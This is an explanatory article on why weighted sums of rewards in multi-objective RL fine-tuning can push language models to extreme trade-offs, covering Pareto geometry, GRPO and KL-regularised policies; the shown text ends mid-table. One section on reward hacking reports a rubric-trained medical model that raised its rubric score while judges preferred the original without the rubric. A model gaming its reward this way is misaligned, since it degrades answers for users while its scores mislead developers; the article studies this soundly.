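# Implicit sacrifice in multi-reward fine-tuning: why weighted sums of rewards can drive language models to extreme trade-offs

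## What happens when a language model is trained on several rewards at once?

Implicit sacrifice is a failure that can occur when developers fine-tune a language model on several goals at once. They score the model's replies on qualities such as accuracy, safety and brevity, add up the scores, and train the model to raise the total. The failure occurs when the total rises but one of the qualities collapses, even though the developers didn't choose that trade-off. For example, a model might learn to give brief replies that no longer answer the question.

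Adding reward scores together can push a model towards extreme trade-offs for geometric reasons, but this depends on conditions that the short version of this popular explanation leaves out. Several of the failures that people attribute to this effect have other causes.

### One pass of training

The training method is reinforcement learning (RL). For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the computer draws one reply at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call a model seen this way a *policy*. RL fine-tuning starts with a model that can already write and changes those probabilities.

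The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model. In each training step, the model generated 16 replies to each of 32 questions, and a scoring program gave every reply a number, the reward. An update to the model's parameters then made the higher-scoring replies slightly more probable and the lower-scoring ones slightly less. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

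What all this maximises is an average. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace the main policy-gradient algorithms for language models back to one objective, the expected reward:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R]$$

Here $R$ is the reward of a reply, and the expectation is over replies sampled from the policy. $R$ has to be a single number.

Most recipes also include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model that training started from. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the distance moved, so the smaller β is, the more the outcome depends on the reward alone. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and, every 400 steps, replaced the starting model with the latest one, so the point from which distance was measured also moved. The company's later paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that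 different subjects need different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can work better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies training with marking schemes, uses no KL penalty in its main runs.

### Where the scores come from, and why developers add them

Some of the separate scores, called reward components here, come from simple rules. DeepSeek used two such components for mathematics and code, and added them with equal weight. The accuracy score came from comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. The format score was for putting the reasoning between the right tags.

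Rules can't reliably score replies to a question that has no single right answer. One substitute is a *reward model*, a second network that learns from examples to predict which replies people would prefer. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of replies and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. Another substitute is a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The Korean company NAVER uses both rules and rubrics to train its medical model. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the model earns reward on exam questions and diagnoses by matching a reference answer. For open consultations, another model writes a rubric for each conversation, with positive weights for what a good reply should do and negative weights for errors it might make. Developers often add a term for length as well. *Scoring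 Higher, Answering Worse* deducts up to half a point from replies longer than 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

So the developer has several numbers for each reply, but the algorithm needs one. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the original problem as maximising each component separately, and point out that in general no single policy maximises them all. Developers usually combine the components into a *weighted sum*, multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding the results.

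$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

A weighted sum with equal weights that add up to one is the arithmetic mean. Weighted sums are attractive mainly because they are convenient. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard single-reward algorithms work on them without modification once the rewards are combined. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also defines a rubric's reward as the weighted sum of its criterion scores. A training run can therefore sum scores twice, first within the rubric and again when the rubric score is combined with the other rewards.

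Adding a reward component can lower a model's score on another, which is fine if someone has examined the trade-off. DeepSeek's model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so the company added a component equal to the share of words in the target language. It found that performance dropped slightly, but made that sacrifice explicitly, keeping the component because people could read the result.

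### From scores to updates

Most of the work on this subject uses an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. GRPO compares each reply with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the reply's *advantage*, the number that sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages it. For a group of $G$ replies with summed rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of reply $i$ is

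$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describe this as the usual practice for several rewards: sum everything, then apply GRPO as if there had only ever been one. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the same formula with the weights written out. (DeepSeek-V3.2 subtracts the mean and skips the division.) Because of the division, multiplying every reward by the same constant changes nothing, so in GRPO a sum and a mean amount to the same thing.

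To see how the formula handles a trade-off, suppose a user asks a delicate medical question. Only four replies are possible, and a developer scores each from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and on safety.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, no precautions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| Partial answer with sensible limits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| Flat refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.58 |
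| Vague and rather risky answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.73 |

We can plot each reply as a point, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. The reckless answer is at the bottom right and the refusal is at the top left. The partial answer is at the midpoint of the line between them, and the vague answer is well below that line, near the origin.

These four points are the *attainable set* for single replies. The averages that policies can reach form a larger attainable set. For example, a policy that gives the reckless answer half the time and refuses the other half also averages (0.5, 0.5), although none of its users ever gets a balanced reply. The two sets are easy to confuse, and much depends on which one an argument is about.

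Under the definition in *GPDPO* (2026), one reply dominates another if it is no worse on every reward and strictly better on at least one. The partial answer dominates the vague one. No reply dominates any of the other three, which make up the *Pareto front*, the set of attainable points where no component can go up unless another goes down. The reckless answer and the refusal are *corner solutions*, points at the ends of the front where one component is near its best and another near its worst.

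GRPO reinforces all three replies on the front equally. The reckless answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.0 for safety, so its mean is 0.5, the same as that of a reply scoring 0.5 on both. Its perfect helpfulness score makes up for its zero on safety, an effect called *compensation*. The two replies therefore earn the same reward, even if the developer would only ever ship the second.

Because of the tie, the reward in this example neither pushes the policy into a corner nor keeps it out of one. If trained models do end up in corners, something else must be pushing them there.

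### "Implicit sacrifice" and its neighbours

The phrase "implicit sacrifice" comes from *C-MORAL*, an April 2026 paper by Gao, Jeon and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Amazon. They train language models to edit drug molecules, improving some properties while leaving others unchanged. They claim that the front between competing drug properties is typically "strictly concave", while lines of equal average score are straight. From this they conclude that maximising an average always ends at a corner of the front, with one easy property at its maximum and another very poor. They call this geometry the root cause of the problem and support their claim with a molecule experiment in which training on a plain mean made the model worse. The argument depends on the meaning of "concave", which reverses depending on whether one is maximising or minimising.

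Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, a paper from Apple, describe a closely related failure called "constraint neglect", in which a strong score on one objective, such as correctness, offsets a critical failure on another, such as safety or formatting. Their example, like the table above, compares a lopsided reply and a balanced one with the same mean score. The term differs slightly from implicit sacrifice because it refers to the failures that the combined reward tolerates, rather than the trade-off that the policy reaches through training.

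Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, use "cross-objective interference" for training that improves some objectives while others degrade. Liang and colleagues use "multi-reward alignment tax" for a compromise policy that does less well than it could on every component, which is nearly the opposite of a corner. Since weighted sums are blamed for extremes in one paper and for mediocre compromises in another, addition alone is unlikely to be the full explanation.

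### Three explanations that are easy to confuse

In the geometric explanation, the trade-off depends on which replies exist and how they score. If the partial answer in the example scored (0.4, 0.4) instead of (0.5, 0.5), its sum would drop to 0.8 and both corners would beat it. At (0.7, 0.7), it would beat both corners. Better training would not change either ranking, because the scores and weights determine it before training starts. If this is the cause, the remedy is a different formula for combining the scores, or different weights.

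The scale and difficulty of the rewards also affect the trade-off. A component whose scores vary a lot from reply to reply strongly influences which replies score above the group's average, whatever the shape of the front. For example, *ProMORNA* (2026), a paper on designing mRNA sequences, replaced its usual method, which rescales each metric separately, with a plain weighted sum of the same five metrics. Predicted stability and translation efficiency dominated the reward early in training, and they improved while all the other metrics got worse. A similar cause led a translation model to stop writing Japanese.

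Differences in difficulty can do similar damage even when the rewards have the same scale. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. Lu and Jiang trained several models on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and a linear weighting quickly sacrificed accuracy for the other two in some of them. By the usual tests, the objectives were not in fundamental conflict. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, could improve on all the objectives under the same training procedures that failed with other models. The rewards were the same, so the difference has to come from the models and how they learn. A front that shows only which replies are possible doesn't capture that difference.

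The remaining explanation is that the policy has learned to exploit a flawed reward, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a medical model before and after training. Strong judge models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the replies without it. Reward hacking can occur without lowering any component reward, because the quality that declines may be one the rubric omits. It can also occur with a single reward. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it feared reward hacking, and it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second RL stage.

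The literature conflates these explanations. *ProMORNA* calls a problem with reward scales "reward hacking", and Liu and colleagues use the same term when an easy reward crowds out a hard one, but both problems can occur even if the scorer is accurate. Gao and colleagues mix two explanations in one claim. They say the model favours the property that is easy to optimise, but their geometric argument applies equally to both ends of the front, so it doesn't explain why a model would finish at one corner rather than the other. They may well be right about their molecules, but how easy a property is to optimise depends on training and can't be inferred from the shape of the front.

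## When does a weighted sum choose an extreme solution?

The geometric explanation for implicit sacrifice compares the Pareto front with the straight lines along which the weighted sum is constant. A compromise can have the highest sum if the front bulges outward, away from the origin, but one of the extremes always does if the front curves inward. The argument is simplest when the attainable set consists of single replies and training finds the one with the highest sum, and it gets more complicated when policies mix replies.

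### Lines of equal reward

Call a reply's two scores $x$ and $y$, and give them positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. All replies with the same weighted sum $c$ lie on the line

$$w_1 x + w_2 y = c$$

With equal weights, the line slopes down at 45 degrees. The reckless answer (1, 0), the partial answer (0.5, 0.5) and the refusal (0, 1) in the medical example tied because they lie on one such line. A higher total gives a parallel line further from the origin, and changing the weights changes the slope. The reply with the highest total is the last one the line touches as it moves outward through the attainable set.

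On an outward-bulging front, that last contact can come partway along the curve, where the curve and the line have the same slope. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) uses this picture to explain why changing the weights can reach every point on a front with a favourable shape. An inward-curving front dips below the straight line between its two ends, so the sliding line passes the dip and last touches the front at an end.

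The proof is short. Write the front as $y = g(x)$, with $x$ running from 0 to 1. If the front curves inward, every point between the ends lies below the straight line that joins them, so for any $t$ between 0 and 1

$$g(t) < (1-t)\,g(0) + t\,g(1)$$

Let $S(t) = w_1 t + w_2\, g(t)$ be the weighted sum at the point where $x = t$. Multiplying the inequality by $w_2$ and adding $w_1 t$ to both sides gives

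$$S(t) < (1-t)\,S(0) + t\,S(1) \le \max\big(S(0),\, S(1)\big)$$

The middle expression is an average of the totals at the two ends, and an average can't be larger than the larger of the two numbers. So at least one end has a higher total than every compromise. This holds for any positive weights, so no choice of them can give a compromise the highest total. The front doesn't have to be smooth, as long as it stays below the line between its ends.

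For an outward-bulging front, the first inequality reverses, so each compromise scores higher than an average of the two ends. This doesn't guarantee that it scores higher than both ends, so a compromise can win, but an end may still win if one weight is large enough.

### Two fronts and a sweep of the weights

A simple family of curves contains both shapes:

$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

Every curve in the family runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the exponent $p$ sets its shape. For $p = 2$ it is a quarter circle, which bulges outward. Its midpoint is about (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41, so with equal weights it beats the corners, which have a sum of 1. For $p = 1/2$ the curve bends inward and its midpoint is (0.25, 0.25), with a sum of 0.5, the lowest on the front. For $p = 1$ the front is a straight line and every point on it has the same sum. In general the midpoint's sum is $2^{1-1/p}$, which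 is greater than 1 exactly when $p > 1$.

Suppose the weight on $x$ rises from 0 to 1 while the weight on $y$ falls from 1 to 0. The best point on each front is then as follows.

| Weight on $x$ | Best point for $p = 2$ | Best point for $p = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | (0.11, 0.99) | (0, 1) |
| 0.30 | (0.39, 0.92) | (0, 1) |
| 0.49 | (0.69, 0.72) | (0, 1) |
| 0.51 | (0.72, 0.69) | (1, 0) |
| 0.70 | (0.92, 0.39) | (1, 0) |
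| 0.90 | (0.99, 0.11) | (1, 0) |

A small change in the weights moves the best point only slightly on the quarter circle. On the inward-curving front, the best point stays at one corner until the weight passes 0.5, then jumps to the other. A developer who notices that safety has collapsed and raises its weight a little may therefore see no effect. If the developer keeps raising it, safety eventually reaches its maximum and helpfulness collapses.

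*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) tests 99 weights on two curves, one of each type. On the unfavourable curve, the weighted sum selected only the two endpoints, although a balanced compromise existed. On the favourable curve, it reached the middle, but many weights still led to an endpoint. The slope of that curve varies only between −1/3 and −8/3, so any weight that gives a flatter or steeper line selects an endpoint. By this calculation, 52 of the 99 weights do so. An endpoint solution therefore does not prove that the front curves inward, since the weights may have been too lopsided for the curve.

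### A constant exchange rate

Economics can also explain this result. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 on $x$ makes up for a loss of 0.1 on $y$, whether $y$ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.1 to 0. Unequal weights change the rate of exchange, but it still doesn't depend on how much of either quality is left. Frommann calls this property of the weighted sum "fully compensatory". Economists call two goods perfect substitutes when a buyer will always swap them at a constant rate. For example, a driver who sees no difference between two brands of petrol buys only the cheaper one.

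The front has its own exchange rate, which is how much $y$ is lost for a small gain in $x$. On the quarter circle, this rate rises as $x$ increases. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers $y$ by only 0.005, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 lowers $y$ by 0.44. Trading $y$ for $x$ therefore raises the weighted sum at first, until the front's rate equals the rate set by the weights.

On the curve with $p = 1/2$, each equal gain in $x$ instead loses less $y$ than the one before. Gaining the first 0.1 of $x$ loses 0.53 of $y$, which sharply lowers the sum at equal weights, but gaining the last 0.1 loses only 0.003. Once a reply is past the midpoint, each further step towards the corner raises the sum by more than the previous step, so a compromise never maximizes it.

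Both patterns are plausible in writing. Shortening a long answer probably removes padding at first and sacrifices accuracy only as the cuts go further. But a program written half in one language and half in another is likely to be worse for every purpose than a program written entirely in either. Which pattern holds for a given pair of rewards has to be tested empirically.

### A reply that no weights can favour

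Real replies are separate points, and the argument doesn't need a curve. Take three replies:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (0, 1)
- C = (0.4, 0.4)

No reply dominates C, because A is worse on the second score and B is worse on the first, so all three are on the Pareto front. If the first score has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1 - w$, A gets a total of $w$, B gets $1 - w$, and C gets 0.4 whatever $w$ is. Since $w$ and $1 - w$ add up to 1, one of them is always at least 0.5, so either A or B always beats C.

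Optimisation researchers call a point like C *unsupported*, meaning that it is on the front but is not the best point for any weighted sum (*ParetoChat*, 2026). *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) assigns to each point the set of weights for which it is best. This set is $w \geq 0.5$ for A, $w \leq 0.5$ for B, and empty for C.

C loses because it lies below (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint between A and B. More generally, a reply loses for any positive reward weights if some weighted average of other replies' scores is higher on every component. That average has a higher weighted sum than the reply. Its weighted sum is also an average of the other replies' weighted sums, so at least one of them must be higher than the reply's. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) gives a version of this result and credits earlier proofs to Koski in 1985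 and to Das and Dennis in 1997.

A rubber band stretched around all the points would trace the boundary of their *convex hull*. A weighted sum can only select points on the outer side of the band, and *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* shows that, for every choice of weights, at least one of the best points is at a corner, where the band bends. This may be one source of the popular idea that linear rewards always lead to corners. But a corner of the hull can be a balanced reply, as C would be if it scored (0.7, 0.7).

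An unsupported reply also isn't always a sign of extreme trade-offs. Suppose the available replies are (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1) and (0.85, 0.35). The reply (0.85, 0.35) lies slightly below the straight line from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), so no choice of weights gives it the highest score. Equal weights still select the balanced reply, (0.71, 0.71), and the developer has lost very little. Implicit sacrifice depends on whether the gap between the reachable replies is wide and contains the compromises that the developer wanted.

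Unsupported points can be common when the options are discrete. According to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019), they may make up most of the Pareto-optimal solutions in optimisation problems with whole-number variables. Language model replies are also discrete, but this doesn't establish how common unsupported points are among them.

Deep Sea Treasure is a small game used as a standard example in reinforcement learning. A submarine looks for treasure, which is worth more the further away it is, but each step takes one point off a second score. The game has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, one for each treasure. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents on weighted sums of the two scores, using 11 weight settings and repeating the experiment ten times. These agents found two of the ten solutions: the nearest treasure and the most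 valuable one. An algorithm that tracks many trade-offs at once, instead of a single total, found nine, so most of the missing solutions were not too hard to learn.

Researchers often judge a set of solutions by its hypervolume, the area that the solutions cover on a plot of the scores. This measure barely reflected the failure. The two extremes alone had a hypervolume of 777.66, which is 97% of the full front's 801.84, even though they offered no compromise.

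### Two meanings of "concave"

Papers usually describe a front as "concave" or "convex", but different papers use the same word for opposite shapes. In mathematics, the graph of a concave function arches above the straight lines between its points, and the graph of a convex function sags below them. The quarter circle is therefore concave, and the curve with $p = 1/2$ is convex. A concave front is the favourable case when the aim is to maximise both scores. *A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019), an economics paper that uses this convention, cites a theorem for this case. If all the objectives are concave and the set of options is convex, every Pareto-optimal solution is best for some choice of weights.

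Engineers often minimise instead, because they want criteria such as mass or drag to be small. The best designs are then at the lower left of the plot, and the line slides towards the origin to the last point where it touches the attainable set. This reverses the roles of the two shapes, so the front that sags towards the origin is now the one with good compromises.

*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is the usual reference for the limits of weighted sums. Das and Dennis work with costs, and note that minimising weighted sums finds points on all parts of the front only when the front is convex. They describe this as already well known and give a geometrical argument for it. Minimisation misses the concave parts of the front, but rewards are maximised, which reverses the sign, so for rewards weighted sums miss the convex parts instead.

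Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, study the same family of curves, with a separate exponent for each objective, but they minimise, which reverses the result. Exponents above 1 become harmful because a plain sum on an arched front moves away from the middle to one of the two ends. The quarter circle is therefore the standard bad case when minimising but harmless when maximising. *Multi-Task Learning on Networks* (2021) covers both conventions, stating that the weighted sum can work well if the front is concave, or convex when minimising.

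Some reinforcement learning papers maximise rewards but still call the harmful shape concave, which adds to the confusion. Shah and Jeewa do this for Deep Sea Treasure, and so does *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), in which one of the comparison methods also found only the game's two extremes. The word may come from the literature on minimisation, or it may mean that the attainable set has a dent in it, as in a concave polygon. Either usage is defensible if the paper includes a plot, but without one the reader has to work out the shape from the conclusion.

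### Testing the claim in C-MORAL

Gao and colleagues claim that averaging rewards leads to corner solutions when the front is "strictly concave". They maximise their rewards, so the claim is false if "concave" has its usual mathematical meaning. A quarter circle is strictly concave, for example, but maximising the arithmetic mean selects its midpoint. If they mean a front that curves inward, the claim is true for single molecules, whatever the weights.

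The appendix's wording doesn't settle which way its "concave" front curves. It contrasts the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, whose curves of equal reward it calls "strictly convex". Those curves have the form $xy = c$ and bend towards the origin, so "convex" has its usual mathematical meaning there. If "concave" does too, the front bulges outward and the arithmetic mean would have been fine. "Concave" presumably means curving inward here, since the appendix's conclusion requires that shape.

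Even on that reading, the argument requires evidence that fronts between drug properties curve inward. Gao and colleagues give binding affinity and drug-likeness as an example of two competing properties, but they neither measure the shape of the front nor cite a source for it. Their molecule experiment can't establish the shape either, because differences in scale or difficulty could produce the same losses.

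The shape of the front also depends on how the developer turns a property into a reward. C-MORAL's full method passes each property that needs improving through an S-shaped curve, which gives 0.5 at a target value, close to 0 well below it and close to 1 well above it. If both targets are modest, a molecule that is a halfway compromise between two properties passes both and scores near 1 on each, so the front bulges outward. If both targets are ambitious, the same molecule fails both and scores near 0 on each, so the front curves inward. The chemistry is the same in both cases, so a claim that the front is "typically strictly concave" has to specify the scoring as well as the drug properties.

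A nonlinear change to the scores can change whether their mean is highest at an extreme reply. Replacing each score on the curve $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y} = 1$ with its fourth root gives new scores that satisfy $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, a quarter circle. Every reply still has the same rank on each component, but the mean is now highest for the balanced reply. Multiplying a score by a constant can't do this, because it has the same effect as changing a weight.

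### More than two components

With three components, the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions. Giagkiozis and Fleming describe the weights as the direction at right angles to it. As with two components, no weights can favour a reply if some average of other replies is better on all components.

Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, added fuel consumption to the submarine game as a third objective and searched exhaustively for the Pareto front. They found 25 points, excluding a useless solution in which the submarine never moves. Nine of the 25 lie inside the convex hull, so no weighted sum can select them. More points may be unreachable, because some of the others could lie on the underside of the hull, where a point is best only if some of the weights are negative.

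A front with three or more components can also bulge outward in one direction and curve inward in another. Consider the front

$$x^2 + y^2 + \sqrt{z} = 1$$

With equal weights, the highest sum is at about (0.71, 0.71, 0). The first two components are balanced equally, but the third is zero. A developer who looked only at the first two would conclude that the weighted sum was working well.

Adding components also reduces the penalty for neglecting any one of them. With two equally weighted components, a reply that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other has a mean of 0.5. With ten, a reply that scores 1 on nine and 0 on the last has a mean of 0.9, so it beats a reply that scores 0.85 on everything. If only one component is at risk of being neglected, giving it more weight can reverse that ranking. But suppose that for each of the ten components there is a reply that scores 0 on it and 1 on the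 rest. Those ten replies average 0.9 on every component, so whatever the weights, at least one of them beats the reply that scores 0.85 on everything.

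## Does the geometric argument apply to a model that samples its answers?

The proof that a weighted sum favours the ends of an inward-curving front is about the scores of single replies, but training maximises the average score over sampled replies. A policy that mixes replies can reach averages that no single reply scores, so the front of average scores never curves inward and the geometric argument does not apply to it. The argument still applies to individual replies, so a policy with balanced average scores may never produce a balanced reply.

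### How mixing changes the front

Take any two policies, one with average scores $(x_1, y_1)$ and the other with $(x_2, y_2)$. A third policy can follow the first with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. Its average scores are

$$\big(p\,x_1 + (1-p)\,x_2,\;\; p\,y_1 + (1-p)\,y_2\big)$$

As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight line between the two original points. The set of attainable averages therefore contains the whole line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. Its front can't curve inward, because directly above any point in a dip there would be a point on the line across the dip, with the same first score and a higher second score.

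Suppose three replies have the scores A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4). No weights favour C, but a policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both components. C is therefore on the Pareto front of single replies but not on the front of averages. With one prompt, the attainable averages are all the points in the smallest convex region that contains the replies' scores.

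Reinforcement learning theory has a general version of this result for *Markov decision processes*. In such a process, an agent observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. When a language model writes a reply, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, considers several rewards that share the same transitions between states. Language models meet this condition because adding a token has the same effect on the text whichever reward scores the result.

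The attainable averages then form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. For a language model with a length limit, such a policy gives one fixed reply to each prompt. Grand-Clément also proves that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum in which all the weights are positive.

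*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves the polytope result for processes that discount later rewards. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves it for long-run averages, where the front is a continuous surface made of flat pieces and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state.

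### Panacea's theorem for language models

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, give a version for language models in particular. Panacea is a method that trains one model to take the weights as an input, so that a user can choose the trade-off after training. Their Theorem 4.1 states that a weighted sum of average scores can recover the whole Pareto front under two assumptions:

- For every choice of weights, the trained model reaches the highest possible value of the combined objective.
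- The model can represent every probability distribution over replies.

The proof starts from the mixing argument that the attainable set is convex because, by the second assumption, the model can represent a mixture of any two policies. Every point on the boundary of a convex set has a straight line through it (a plane, if there are three components) that touches the set without cutting into it. The direction perpendicular to that line gives the weights for which the point is best.

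One step of the proof needs a small correction. Zhong and colleagues include the KL penalty in each objective and treat a mixture's penalty as equal to the average of the two policies' penalties. It is at most that average, because the KL divergence is a convex function of the policy. A mixture therefore does at least as well as the proof requires, and the front still can't curve inward.

They describe the two assumptions as easy to satisfy, but the second can't hold literally. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{450}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, and no network has enough parameters to set all their probabilities independently. The geometric argument only requires that the model can represent something close to the mixture of any two policies it can represent.

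### Weights that reach a compromise without selecting it

By the theorem, every Pareto-optimal average is best for some weights, but other averages may be equally good for those weights. In the example with A, B and C, the front of averages is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With equal weights, every point on that line has the same weighted sum, so always giving A, always giving B and every mixture of the two are equally good. With any other weights, one end of the line is best, so no weights make the balanced average (0.5, 0.5) the only best one.

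The same happens on every flat face of a polytope. For any weights, at least one of the best policies gives a single fixed reply to each prompt, and that reply can be extreme. Mixing replaces the dip in the front with a flat edge, and something other than the weights has to determine where on that edge the policy ends up.

### Balanced averages, extreme replies

Whether the mixture of A and B is better than C depends on what the scores measure. If the component is length and the developer wants to limit the computing bill, the average is the right measure, because a mixture of long and short replies costs the same as replies that are all of medium length. The average is usually the wrong measure for safety, because a patient who gets a reckless answer gains nothing from another patient's refusal. The drug molecules in C-MORAL are a similar case, since a chemist needs one molecule with all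 the required properties and can't average two.

A developer who cares about the difference has to decide when to combine the scores. One option is to combine the components of each reply and then average over replies. The other is to average each component first and then combine the averages. For a combining formula $f$, the two objectives are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad f\big(\mathbb{E}[r_1], \dots, \mathbb{E}[r_n]\big)$$

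The literature calls the first the *expected scalarised return* and the second the *scalarised expected return*. For a weighted sum they are equal, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For other formulas they can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose $f$ takes the lower of the two scores:

| Policy | Average scores | Minimum of each reply, then averaged | Minimum of the averages |
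|---|---|---|---|
| A half the time, B half the time | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Combining the scores reply by reply favours C, and combining the averages favours the mixture. A weighted sum can't favour balanced replies over balanced averages, because it gives the same result either way.

The distinction is easy to miss, even within one paper. Panacea's theorem also covers a second formula, which raises whichever component falls furthest short of its ideal value after weighting. Zhong and colleagues apply this formula to the averages in the theorem but to each reply in their reinforcement learning objective. This changes the problem and its best policy.

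When scores are combined reply by reply, each reply has a single reward, so always giving the reply with the highest reward is optimal. The best policy may have to randomise if averages are combined by a nonlinear formula instead. Luo and Pappas show that a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies is then enough for $K$ objectives, provided that improving any one objective always raises the formula's value. GRPO compares individual replies, so a formula built into its reward function combines scores reply by reply.

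### Different corners for different prompts

Averages can hide extreme replies even when the policy doesn't randomise at all. Suppose that users ask two kinds of medical question equally often, and the possible replies have these scores for helpfulness and safety:

| Reply | Question about doses | Question about symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Partial answer | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
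| Refusal | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 1.0) |

With equal weights, the full answer has the highest sum for questions about doses, and the refusal has the highest sum for questions about symptoms. A policy that chooses these responses averages (0.55, 0.55) over the two kinds of question, while one that always gives the partial answer averages only (0.5, 0.5). On a chart of average scores, the first policy looks balanced and better, even though it gives reckless advice about doses and refuses to discuss symptoms.

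With many prompts, such a policy can even produce a smooth front. Suppose that a full answer always scores (1, 0) and a refusal scores $(0, s)$, where $s$ varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts because refusing matters more for some questions than for others. The best policies answer the prompts with low $s$ and refuse the rest. If the policy answers a share $t$ of the prompts, its average scores are

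$$x = t, \qquad y = \int_t^1 s\,ds = \frac{1 - t^2}{2}$$

This curve bulges outward. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 0.5, the best average moves gradually from one end to the other, as it does on the quarter circle. Yet every reply is still either a refusal or a full answer. Each prompt switches between the two at its own weight, and averaging over many prompts makes the change gradual. The front of averages can therefore bulge outward even when every reply is extreme.

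### What the KL penalty does

If training includes a KL penalty, one can calculate the best policy exactly. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the policy gives reply $y$ to a certain prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the starting model's probability, and $R(y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(y)$ for the weighted sum. Training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

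Now define a new policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for the reward gives $R(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting that into the objective cancels the starting model's probabilities and leaves

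$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is β times the KL distance between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Zhong and colleagues use this formula for summed rewards, and *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) derives it for single-step choices.

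The formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. If A, B and C have equal starting probabilities, it gives the following results.

| Weights | β | A | B | C | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | (0.47, 0.47) |
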